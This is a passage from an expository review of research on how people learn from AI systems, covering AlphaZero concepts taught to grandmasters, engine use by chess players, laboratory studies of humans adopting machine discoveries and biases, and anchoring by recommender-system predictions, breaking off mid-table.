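In this formula, *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th training position, *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the set of the teacher's probabilities for the legal moves, and *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the student's set. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are identical. The researchers then counted how often the student chose the same move as the teacher in prototypes the student had never seen. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

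The students that trained on prototypes learned much faster. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play training. They also improved more on random positions than the comparison students did, so the prototypes may be better training material in general. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, ran both sets through the network, and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They then asked which set of directions could better rebuild the concept:

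novelty = min ‖*v* − Σᵢ βᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σᵢ γᵢ*a*ᵢ‖².

The *h*ᵢ are *k* directions from human games, and the *a*ᵢ are *k* directions from AlphaZero's. The multipliers βᵢ and γᵢ are chosen to rebuild *v* as closely as possible, so each term is the smallest squared error achievable. Suppose there are three activations, and human games vary only in the first two while AlphaZero's vary only in the first and third. For the concept (0.6, 0, 0.8), the best rebuilding from human games is (0.6, 0, 0), which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's games rebuild it exactly, so its novelty is 0.64 − 0 = 0.64. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original vectors survived both filters.

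A positive score means that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games. People may still know the pattern but seldom get the chance to use it, or they may have judged it too risky. Grandmasters' reactions to the positions are better evidence of whether it is new to them.

### A detour with a bishop

One of the surviving concepts includes a puzzle in which White must choose a ninth move. The grandmaster given this puzzle chose 9.Be3, which brings a bishop into play on the square e3. This natural move follows the usual advice to develop the pieces and control the centre.

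AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, putting the bishop on a more aggressive square, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. White has used two moves and Black one, so the position is the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

That pawn matters because Black's king is about to take shelter behind it. In one continuation, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's other knight then jumps to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. In AlphaZero's line, White ignores the threat and takes the knight with a pawn. Almost any player would move the queen to safety, because one of the first rules players learn is not to give up a more valuable piece for less valuable ones. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the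 bishop. Players value a queen at 9 points and a knight or bishop at 3, so White has given up 9 points in return for 6 and the pawn captured earlier.

When strong players sacrifice a queen, it is usually to force checkmate or win the material back within a few moves. Here White gets no immediate return and goes on developing pieces, but gains a lasting attack. White's pawn capture has opened the column in front of the h6 pawn, and the king, which would have protected that pawn on h7, can't protect it on h6. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in this position but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7, so the sacrifice works because of the apparently pointless detour.

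After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" and explained that the pawn on h6 would be a target for White's advancing pawns. Provoking such a weakness is a familiar human idea, and the researchers say the novelty is the queen sacrifice that the move prepares. But the sacrifice appears only in a side line. In AlphaZero's main line, Black exchanges knights at once and White keeps a slight advantage with ordinary moves. A player could therefore find 9.Bg5 without thinking of the sacrifice.

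The concept is also hard to describe. In another of its puzzles, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn away from White's own king, which normally exposes the king to attack. Schut and colleagues concede that the link between the two examples is not obvious. They compared the concept's vector with human-named concepts and found connections to gaining space and recapturing pieces. However, 29% of all possible pairs in their comparison were connected, so a connection is weak evidence of what a concept means.

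### Four grandmasters, before and after

The earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home in three phases. They first had two hours to solve four puzzles for each of three concepts, or four concepts in one case. They then spent an hour studying the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they had two hours to solve an equal number of new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, counting the first set twice.

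| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The journal version prints the fourth grandmaster's second score as 7 of 15, but the percentages fit 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, and the number of correct answers nearly doubled. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The journal version reports a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but that figure can't be right. If eight rises and two falls add up to 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts, the standard error is at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Luck alone is still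 an unlikely explanation, but much less unlikely than the published figure implies.

A bigger worry than luck is that the study had no control group and used different puzzles before and after the teaching. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder than the other. Having another grandmaster solve the same sets in reverse order would have exposed a difference in difficulty, but none did.

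The grandmasters may have learned what kinds of moves the test rewarded. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players this strong are less susceptible. Their puzzle selection makes the problem worse, because they kept positions in which a slightly weaker AlphaZero had missed the best move, so the obvious move was wrong unusually often. A player who noticed this could score better by distrusting their first idea, without learning any of the concepts. In an ordinary game, where the natural move is usually fine, the same habit would waste time and might lose points.

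When the researchers taught networks, they controlled for this problem by training some student networks on random positions. They could have run a similar control here by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then giving them the same final puzzles. If those players had improved as much, the cause would have been general priming or practice.

Some individual answers are more persuasive evidence of learning than the totals. The grandmaster who missed 9.Bg5 solved none of that concept's four puzzles at first, but later solved two of four new ones. In one of these two, the correct move forces an enemy rook onto a passive square before White acts elsewhere. In the other, a quiet bishop move prevents a pawn advance. Both moves restrict the opponent's plans, as the researchers say the concept does, but so do many good moves that strong players already know.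 Another concept involved giving up material for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle from the first phase but missed a related one in the last phase, and the researchers count this concept as not learned.

### When AlphaZero's move is the answer key

In this study, the researchers marked an answer correct only if it was AlphaZero's move and the written reasoning behind it was not wrong. Checking the reasoning helps guard against lucky guesses, but the scores still measure agreement with AlphaZero, and have the same problem as engine scores in Go.

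The team checked that AlphaZero's evaluations were stable and matched the results when it played the positions out against itself, but they did not require its move to be clearly better than the alternatives. One endgame, which they concede was a poor puzzle, was a draw in which several other moves were equally good. They also removed positions that appear in endgame tablebases (databases that give the exact result with perfect play) because the solutions were already known, which left no positions with a perfect outside check.

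Another drawn endgame shows most clearly how AlphaZero's standard differs from a sensible human one. AlphaZero, playing Black, advances a pawn to g4, which forces an immediate draw. It rates this as highly as any other drawing move because it evaluates moves against an opponent as strong as itself. The grandmaster pointed out that Black could play on without risk and give White chances to make a mistake, and called the pawn move "practically definitely a wrong move". Against human opponents, that is surely correct. Someone who had adopted AlphaZero's standard would have scored a point in the study for choosing this move, but would give up winning chances by playing it in a tournament.

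In other positions, the grandmasters changed their minds in AlphaZero's favour. One wanted to sacrifice a bishop for an attack, but AlphaZero's analysis showed that this led only to a draw, whereas a modest pawn move kept White's advantage. The grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional" and explained that the pawn move worked because Black had no way to break through, so White could take control of two important squares. Other players could check this reasoning. The comments are better evidence of learning than the scores, because they show players telling AlphaZero's good advice from its bad advice. But the players were commenting on solutions they had just seen, so the comments don't show that they could find the next one unaided.

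A better test would have the players play out positions against human opponents some weeks later. If the concepts helped, players who had learned them would get better results than equally strong players who had not. Such a test would also reveal moves that only AlphaZero can follow up. In one puzzle, AlphaZero keeps the queens on the board in a dangerous position because it has calculated a tactical defence several moves ahead. The grandmaster admired the idea but said they would have been worried about the attack.

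### The first sparring partners

For most chess players, training with a computer began as playing against one. The chess computers sold from 1977 were much weaker than leading players, but they were always available. According to Bilalić and colleagues, Gaessler and Piezunka's *Training with AI* (2023) compared West German players, who had access to these machines in the 1980s, with Soviet players, who lacked similar access. The West Germans improved more over the decade, and the machines helped only players who were weaker than the machine.

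The two countries differed in many other ways, including how they trained players. But a general advantage of living in West Germany should have helped players both weaker and stronger than the computers, so the second finding makes the computers a more likely cause. It also shows that people can learn from a machine without adopting its judgements. Playing against a computer is mostly a form of practice, because players have to find their own moves and deal with the results, without being told which move was best.

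By this reasoning, the best players could learn little from computers until the machines caught up with them. Bilalić and colleagues tested this using 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021, played by each year's top 20 players, top 20 under the age of 20, top 20 over 65, and their opponents. They scored each move with a modern version of Stockfish and looked for sudden changes in the late 1990s, when home computers became strong enough to challenge leading players and the internet gave everyone access to large collections of games, and in the late 2010s, when neural-network engines modelled on AlphaZero arrived.

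The top 20 players improved gradually over the 37 years, with no clear break in their accuracy. Only the juniors improved suddenly around 1999, and they kept improving afterwards. This fits the idea that people who were still forming their understanding of the game had the most to gain. The record for the youngest grandmaster fits it too. Bobby Fischer's record of 15 years and 6 months stood from 1958 to 1991, but by 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. Engines and the internet both changed training in the 1990s, so neither piece of evidence can separate their effects. The accuracy of the top 20 also closely tracked the strength of the best available engine (a correlation of 0.75), but any two things that rise over the same period will be correlated.

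The second generation of engines had no visible effect on the best players. Players over 65 did improve in the mid-2010s, but they began improving before the new engines appeared, and the data on them are sparse. In Go, by contrast, the quality of professional moves rose sharply within a year. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that chess players had less left to learn because they had already trained for years with engines far stronger than any human. Neural networks added fewer than 30 Elo points to the engines' lead over humans in chess, whereas they quickly took Go programs from well below professional level to well above it.

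The study's design may explain part of the contrast. Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of every game because players at this level know them from theory. In Go, the engines' influence is clearest in the opening. If neural networks changed how grandmasters open chess games, the study would have missed much of the effect.

Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, changed his style after AlphaZero appeared. In 2019 he called AlphaZero his "hero" and said he had become a very different player in style. From 2018 he more often gave up material for active pieces, much as AlphaZero does. He then played a record 125 elite games without a loss, winning 42 and drawing 83. But his moves in those years scored no better with the Stockfish engine than they had at his peak in 2012–13. His results are a check independent of engine scores, and they suggest that the new style served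 him well against human opponents. One player's run can't show that AlphaZero was the reason, but it does show that a player can take a great deal from a machine without agreeing more with an engine.

### Who looks at the engine's answers

Most players now use engines differently, to review their finished games. On Lichess, a free, non-profit chess site, anyone can have Stockfish analyse a game. The analysis shows how much each move gained or lost and what the best move would have been. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied how 52,000 people used this feature for their first 50 games against the site's computer opponents. It used these games because Lichess records that someone has analysed a game but not who did so, and in a game against a computer only one player is human.

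Although the feature is free, 71% of the players never used it in those games. The others tended to use it when reviewing the game was pleasant. Players looked at the analysis after 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses. Stronger players were more willing to examine their losses.

On average, players who used the engine learned no more than they would have without it. In the raw data, each analysed loss was associated with a gain of 0.05 percentage points in the accuracy of later games, and each analysed win with a fall of 0.05 points. But keen players are more likely both to study their defeats and to improve by other means, such as solving puzzles. To separate the effect of feedback from that of motivation, Riedl and Bogert first predicted when each player would use the feature. They used two predictors that they assumed had no direct effect on the quality of play: whether the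 player had used the feature before, and how many games other people had analysed that day. They treated whatever the prediction failed to explain as a stand-in for motivation and included it when they estimated how feedback affected performance. Both associations then disappeared.

This conclusion depends on an assumption that may not hold. Players may well first use the analysis when they start to take chess seriously, which would affect their play directly. The finding also describes feedback as people actually used it, often after wins and perhaps with little thought, so it doesn't show that careful study of an engine's analysis is useless. Still, the result is more credible because Stockfish both gave the feedback and scored the later games. Players who had merely learned to choose moves it rates highly should have appeared to improve, but on average players did not.

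Riedl and Bogert also conclude that engine feedback widens the gap between strong and weak players. Each analysed game was associated with an improvement of 0.037 points for the stronger half of players and 0.021 for the weaker half, and the stronger half analysed more of their losses. But these estimates aren't corrected for motivation. If feedback causes no improvement on average, it is an unlikely cause of the widening gap, which may only reflect keen players improving faster with or without it. Riedl and Bogert accept that the pattern may not be causal. Among Go professionals, the weaker players gained more, and in the 1980s only players below the machine's level benefited. Overall, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that engines help stronger players more.

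### Fewer openings

Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) note in *Mixture of Masters* that many chess professionals have warned that engines could make everyone play alike. Riedl and Bogert found that groups of Lichess players who had received more feedback played less varied openings (a correlation of −0.59). Individuals also became more likely to repeat an opening they had used recently, and this effect was larger among stronger players.

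Players who like to specialise might also like to use engines, so this does not show that feedback *caused* the narrowing. To test this, Riedl and Bogert used changes to the site as natural experiments, events that alter people's circumstances roughly as an experimenter might. Lichess released 42 major updates between 2020 and 2023, and the release notes for 24 of them mentioned the analysis feature. Most players would not have known that an update was coming, so those playing just before it should resemble those playing just after. Riedl and Bogert compared the diversity of openings in the 15 days before and after each update. They also did this for 100 random dates, to check that the method would not find changes where nothing had happened.

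Diversity fell by 0.14 standard deviations after updates to the analysis feature, rose by 0.19 after the other updates, and barely changed around the random dates. With 30 days on each side, it fell by 0.27 after the analysis updates and rose by 0.17 after the others.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but it has weaknesses. The updates show an effect of *feedback* only if they led people to use more of it. They also came about once every three weeks, so the days after one update were often the days before another, and the longer comparison nearly always included several updates. Riedl and Bogert suggest that the rise after unrelated updates occurred because many of them improved the site's puzzles and lessons, which expose players to a wider range of positions. That is plausible, but it means that updates can affect openings without changing engine feedback. The fall after analysis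 updates was only just statistically significant when comparing the 15 days before and after. The study makes it likely that feedback narrows the range of openings but doesn't establish by how much.

Less variety isn't always a loss, since players may have converged by learning to replace bad openings with good ones. Riedl and Bogert can't rule this out. They reply that the narrowing was concentrated among players who had used the engine, but learning from the engine would produce the same pattern. Their finding about performance is a stronger reply, because better openings should have raised these players' accuracy, and after the correction it did not rise. This isn't conclusive either, since a small improvement in the first few moves might not be visible in the accuracy of a whole game. But it remains possible that many players adopted the engine's habits and gained little from them.

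### A concept or the best move?

The studies tested learning differently, so their results don't establish that teaching a concept works and showing the best move doesn't. The grandmasters took their final test shortly after the lesson, on puzzles chosen to match it, whereas Riedl and Bogert looked for improvement in whole games played later. They might also have found a gain if they had given Lichess users a few puzzles closely related to the mistakes those users had just reviewed.

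The two kinds of lesson were also more alike than they sound. Nobody explained a concept to the grandmasters. They saw AlphaZero's best moves with continuations, which is roughly what any engine provides. But they studied four positions selected because the same vector separated good lines from bad in all of them, so they could look for what the positions had in common. They also had to give their own answers before they saw AlphaZero's. A Lichess user gets the best move for every position in a game, one after another, and has to notice without help that the mistake on move 14 resembles one from last week. This works well for learning a correction or a favourite opening, but poorly for finding a general idea.

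The only direct comparison is from student networks, which learned more from positions grouped by concept than from random positions with equally good answers. The advantage carried over to new positions. The same comparison would be easy to run with club players. One group would study positions that share a concept, another the same number of unrelated positions, and a third would spend the time playing. All three would then play rated games against opponents unaware of the experiment. Club players would also be easier to recruit than grandmasters, but Schut and colleagues suspect that only top experts could absorb concepts this advanced, so the lessons would have to be simpler.

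How players learn from a machine could also affect how diverse their ideas are. On Lichess, everyone gets answers from the same engine, and their openings become more alike. In the grandmaster study, each player studied different concepts. If a coach did this with a whole team, the players could learn different ideas from the same machine.

Schut and colleagues would also like learners to be able to play their rejected move against AlphaZero and see how it replies. In the study, a grandmaster who preferred 9.Be3 could read a few lines of analysis but could not test other ideas. Playing on would let learners find out why their move was worse, or that it was no worse for a human player.

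## Laboratory experiments: people learn a machine's discoveries and its errors

In Go and chess, researchers mostly used engines to judge what people had learned from engines. Laboratory experiments can avoid this circularity because the experimenters set the task and know the right answers. They can also have a machine give wrong advice to see whether people adopt its errors as readily as its discoveries.

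### Passing on a machine's discovery

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) studied whether a machine's solution would persist as people passed it on. Each player saw a map of six points joined by arrows. Following an arrow won or lost a fixed number of points (−100, −20, +20 or +140), and the player had 15 seconds to enter a path of eight moves. When a path starts with a large loss, people often stop considering what comes after it, a habit called aversive pruning. They might take three safe moves worth 20 points each, for a total of 60, and overlook a path that loses 100 and then wins 140 twice, for a total of 180.

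The researchers built 800 maps, half of which rewarded this habit and half of which punished it. On each map they ran two chains of eight players, in which every player after the first watched the previous player's path and saw its score. One chain was all people, and in the other an algorithm took the second turn. The algorithm was no better at the task than a person, but it had the opposite habit and readily explored paths with large losses. It copied the previous player's path if that path scored higher than its own. The 177 participants played up to 80 maps each, never the same one twice.

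On the maps where the human habit led to low scores, people who played directly after the algorithm scored 30.8 points more than people at the same stage of an all-human chain. This equals about eight turns of improvement in the all-human chains, which gained only 3.9 points a turn. The next player's advantage was about 13 points, which is not clearly different from zero, and later players had none. The chains that included the algorithm had lost most of what they gained from it, since the all-human chains improved by only about 8 points over those two turns.

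Players copied more moves from paths with high scores. But when a person's path and the algorithm's had the same score, players copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's. Distrust of machines can't explain this, because nobody told players whose path they were watching. In all-human chains, too, players copied less from paths that contained more large losses. The most likely explanation is that each player dropped some of the moves that looked bad, until none of the algorithm's solution was left.

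A chain in this experiment could pass on only one answer to one puzzle, but the same group later designed a task in which people had to learn a general strategy. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to make ten moves through networks whose links became visible only as they reached them. A player who avoided losses could earn at most 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. Accepting three early losses of 50 points gave access to links worth 400, so the highest score was 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650. Nobody saw the same network in two rounds, so memorising a path did not help.

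The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight founding players were programs that had discovered the strategy by trial and error after about five minutes of training. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. The learner watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them, and then tried each network alone. Finally, the learner solved four new networks for the next generation to study.

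In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the 15 populations that included machines, 90% of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. In nine of these populations, the strategy survived to the last generation, whose members had never watched a machine play. In each generation of learners, between 30% and 50% also described the strategy in writing, although they knew that nobody in the next generation would read their descriptions. These players had learned a concept, since they could state it and use it on new networks.

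The count of 9 of 15 overstates how secure the strategy was, because a population counted as having kept it if just one of its eight players scored above 2,000 in each generation. The average advantage over all-human populations also shrank, from 405 points among the machines' direct pupils to 229 in the last generation, so the strategy may have been fading here too, but more slowly.

The two experiments differed in several ways, any of which could explain why the second benefit lasted longer.

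| | 2022 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What players could pass on | A path through one map | A strategy for new networks |
| Machine's skill | About the same as a person's | Far above almost everyone's |
| Machines in each group | One, in the second turn | Three of the eight founders |
| Choice of teacher | None | One of five, with scores shown |
| Practice | One viewing of one path | Four networks, each watched, repeated and retried |

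Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery will last if it is too hard for people to make themselves, easy enough for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. In their computer simulation, introducing machines helped only when simulated people learned from the highest scorer they could see. When they learned from someone chosen at random, the machines made no lasting difference.

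The researchers had to adjust the task to meet these conditions. In pilot experiments, people found the simple strategies without help and could not learn those that required long, exact sequences of moves. The final experiment therefore shows that people can keep using a machine's discovery after the machine is gone, but not how often this would happen outside the laboratory.

### Teaching specialists to see something new

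The players in these experiments had to work out the strategy from examples, while researchers studying the eye have tried to describe in words what a neural network detects. Ophthalmologists can't normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but networks can. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reports a network trained on 84,743 photographs. Given a randomly chosen male eye and a randomly chosen female eye, the network had a 93% chance of rating the male eye as more likely to be male, compared with 50% for guessing.

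Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network on only 3,306 retinal photographs to tell male from female eyes, then tried to find out which features it used. They mapped the areas that most affected its answers, and altered photographs to make them look more male or more female to the network. From these images, they identified 14 possible differences between the sexes. Nine appeared to be real when the researchers measured them in 100 new photographs, but only five of those nine were confirmed in another 400. Male eyes had a greater total length of blood vessels, with more branches and more branching points. They also had more vessels in the upper part of the retina on the side nearer the temple, and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

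Nine of the 14 ideas therefore failed one test or the other, although all had seemed to fit the pictures. A doctor who learned the full list would have learned mostly distinctions that the evidence did not support. The patients' recorded sex served as the outside check.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each of the test's 100 questions, participants saw a male and a female eye side by side and had to pick the male one. The lesson took about 15 minutes. It began with a short illustrated presentation, followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown after each.

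| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups had been guessing before the lesson. Afterwards they did about as well as the researchers' own network, which scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of photographs, equivalent to choosing correctly in 66% and 73% of such pairs. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having adopted everything the network had learned. But equal scores don't show that people and the network were right about the same eyes. Networks trained on many more photographs also score higher, so the photographs contain much more information than this network used.

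It is also unclear how much the explanation contributed, because everyone received both the presentation and the practice. Practice alone can improve performance. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), online workers who received no tips got better at their task with experience.

Some indirect evidence suggests that being told what to look for was important. The ophthalmologists had presumably seen many retinas of patients whose sex they knew without noticing the difference, and after the lesson they did no better than novices. Delavari and colleagues compare this with earlier research on telling male from female chicks, a task that normally takes long experience. Novices in that research matched professionals once they had been told about one simple distinguishing feature. In both cases, finding the feature seems to have been harder than learning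 to use it. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) found that lessons in machine-discovered strategies also made people better at problems requiring up to eight steps of planning.

### Learning a machine's errors

People can learn a machine's mistakes in much the same way. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers then classified the sets as sad 65% of the time.

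Networks can exaggerate a small bias when the answers they learn from are inconsistent. Suppose the answers were random, except that 53% of them were "sad". The faces would not help to predict the answers, so a network would be right most often by always answering "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on answers like these, it answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on almost perfectly accurate answers with the same small bias, the bias did not grow.

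Another 50 people then judged faces alongside the network that said "sad" 65% of the time. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, their first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time, a rise of 0.84 standard deviations, and this rose to 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its tendency and were not just copying.

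The network was still slightly more accurate than the people it had learned from, judging 66% of the sets correctly compared with their 63%. Someone no more accurate than those people could therefore have gained a little accuracy by adopting all the network's answers, but also acquired its bias.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, working with three programs in turn. One program was always correct. Another overestimated by about 25 percentage points. The third made errors that were just as large on average, but in both directions. People again gave their own estimates before seeing the program's.

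With the accurate program, participants' average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 (0.32 standard deviations). With the biased one, their estimates went from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high (0.28 standard deviations). The program with scattered errors had no significant effect on either measure. The effects were larger when separate groups of 50 people worked with only one program for longer. The accurate program reduced errors by 3.6 points, and the biased one produced a bias of 5.0 points, about a fifth of the program's own bias.

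Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, briefly viewed some of these images, and then chose again. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterward. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. Because the question has no definite right answer, the result is better evidence that the images influenced participants than that participants made errors.

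All of these measurements took place during the interaction or just after it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) examined what people do after the AI is removed. Participants classified images of simulated tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 images, but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells. In an experiment with 199 people, those who saw its advice misclassified 35% of these images, compared with 6% for those working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the people it had advised still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for those who had always worked alone.

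These participants had probably learned something from the AI's errors. They also saw five new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, and classified an average of 2.9 of them in the direction of the AI's mistake, compared with 2.2 in the other group. The earlier result could mean that people needed time to start paying full attention again, but inattention alone would not favour one direction.

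Knowing how to do the task did little to protect people from the AI's mistakes. In another experiment, people who first worked alone misclassified 7% of the difficult images, then 37% once the AI began advising them. Across the whole experiment, 81% of participants reported noticing mistakes in the advice.

### Believing that a machine is answering

In the face experiment, people who worked with a human partner did not become significantly more biased. But the human partners said "sad" only about 55% of the time, so they had less bias to pass on, and this comparison alone can't show that people learn more readily from machines. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more versions, telling participants in one that the network was a person and in the other that the person was an AI.

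| Real partner | What participants believed | Rise in "sad" answers (points) | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| Person | AI | 2.5 | 31.8% |
| Person | Person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11.3% |

The label had a large effect on whether people changed their answers. They did so about as often for a person they believed to be an AI as for an actual AI. What they learned depended more clearly on their partner's answers than on the label. The label affected how their bias developed over time, but its average effect on bias was not statistically significant.

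If people adopt a machine's errors because they trust it, a warning might help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the tissue task with 175 students. They told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another, equivalently, that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure.

| What the students were told | Errors on the difficult images, with the AI | Errors after the AI had gone |
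|---|---|---|
| 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

The pattern suggests that mentioning errors works best, but the statistical support is limited. The only clear difference was between the first and third groups, in the second half of their time with the AI. After the AI was removed, the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that a warning makes people follow bad advice less often, but weaker evidence that it stops them from learning the error. In a later experiment in the same paper, people who received a general warning still made more mistakes than people who had no AI.

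The students who received no figure gave the closest estimate of how often the AI had been wrong (22%, when the true rate was 17%), yet they followed its errors the most. Knowing roughly how often a machine is wrong doesn't help people much unless they can also tell when it is wrong.

### Does it matter whether the machine is right?

Accuracy does not by itself make a machine more influential. Glickman and Sharot compared the effects of the accurate and biased dot programs on a common scale and found them equally large, although people thought the accurate program had influenced them more. Participants never learned the true percentage, so they had no reliable way to tell which program to trust. The programs' consistency mattered more than their accuracy. People could learn an error that always went in the same direction, but not scattered errors of the same size.

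In the 2025 network experiment, correctness mattered because the correct strategy earned more points and people chose their teachers by their points. But habits can still keep people from following a strategy that visibly pays off. Players in the 2022 experiment could also see how well a path had scored, yet they still dropped the moves that went through large losses.

Habits might also help an error spread. The face network exaggerated a tendency that people already showed slightly in their first few trials, and nobody tested whether they would have learned a bias toward "happy" as quickly. But an existing tendency isn't necessary, since people had no significant bias in the dot task before they learned one from the program.

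It is still unknown whether a good explanation favours true concepts over false ones. Participants in the retinal study were taught only differences that had passed both tests. Nine other differences had failed, and another group could have been taught those with equally clear illustrations. Without practice pairs to show them their mistakes, that group might have finished the lesson just as confident as the first.

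The same question arises about payoffs. In the network experiment the scores were accurate, so choosing the highest scorer meant choosing a good teacher. A further experiment could show inflated scores beside players who used a worse strategy. If learners chose those players and kept the strategy, that would show that the *displayed* payoff drives adoption. Go professionals who study with an engine already depend on a displayed payoff, the engine's win rates.

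## Recommender systems: users who take on predicted ratings and labels

A recommender system chooses which films, songs or products to show someone by predicting what that person will like. Whereas the experimenters knew the right answer in most of the laboratory tasks, only the users of a recommender system can provide it, by reporting what they enjoyed. If a prediction influences those reports, it also influences the answers used to score the system.

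A recommender system works from records of what its users have rated, clicked on or listened to. A common method, item-based collaborative filtering, predicts someone's rating of a new film from their ratings of similar films. Two films count as similar if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. If a user gave one film 5 stars and another 3, and the new film is three times as similar to the first as to the second, a simple weighted average predicts (3 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 4 = 4.5 stars. Systems can also group people with similar histories, or artists with overlapping audiences, into clusters. Once somebody names a cluster, users can talk about it and apply the name to themselves.

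### A predicted rating on the screen

In *Is seeing believing* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested whether predicted ratings influence users' opinions by asking people to rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction gave much the same ratings again. When people saw a "predicted" rating one point above or below their original, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. However, users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

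These people were remembering films they had seen earlier, so the number might have filled gaps in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues avoided this problem in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011) by having people rate things they had just watched or read. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. Most of them saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, some before the episode and some after. In the second, 197 people each watched a show they had not seen before. A real recommender predicted their ratings, and the researchers showed each person the prediction unchanged, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. In the third, 61 people rated jokes alongside a recommender's predictions, most of which the researchers had altered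 by up to 1.5 points.

The table compares the ratings people gave after the highest and lowest numbers, which were 3 points apart in every case.

| What people rated | Number shown | Difference in their ratings | Share of the 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom episode | Invented, before viewing | 0.70 | 23% |
| Sitcom episode | Invented, after viewing | 0.55 | 18% |
| Various TV shows | Real prediction ± 1.5, before viewing | 0.52 | 17% |
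| Jokes | Real prediction ± 1.5 | 1.06 | 35% |

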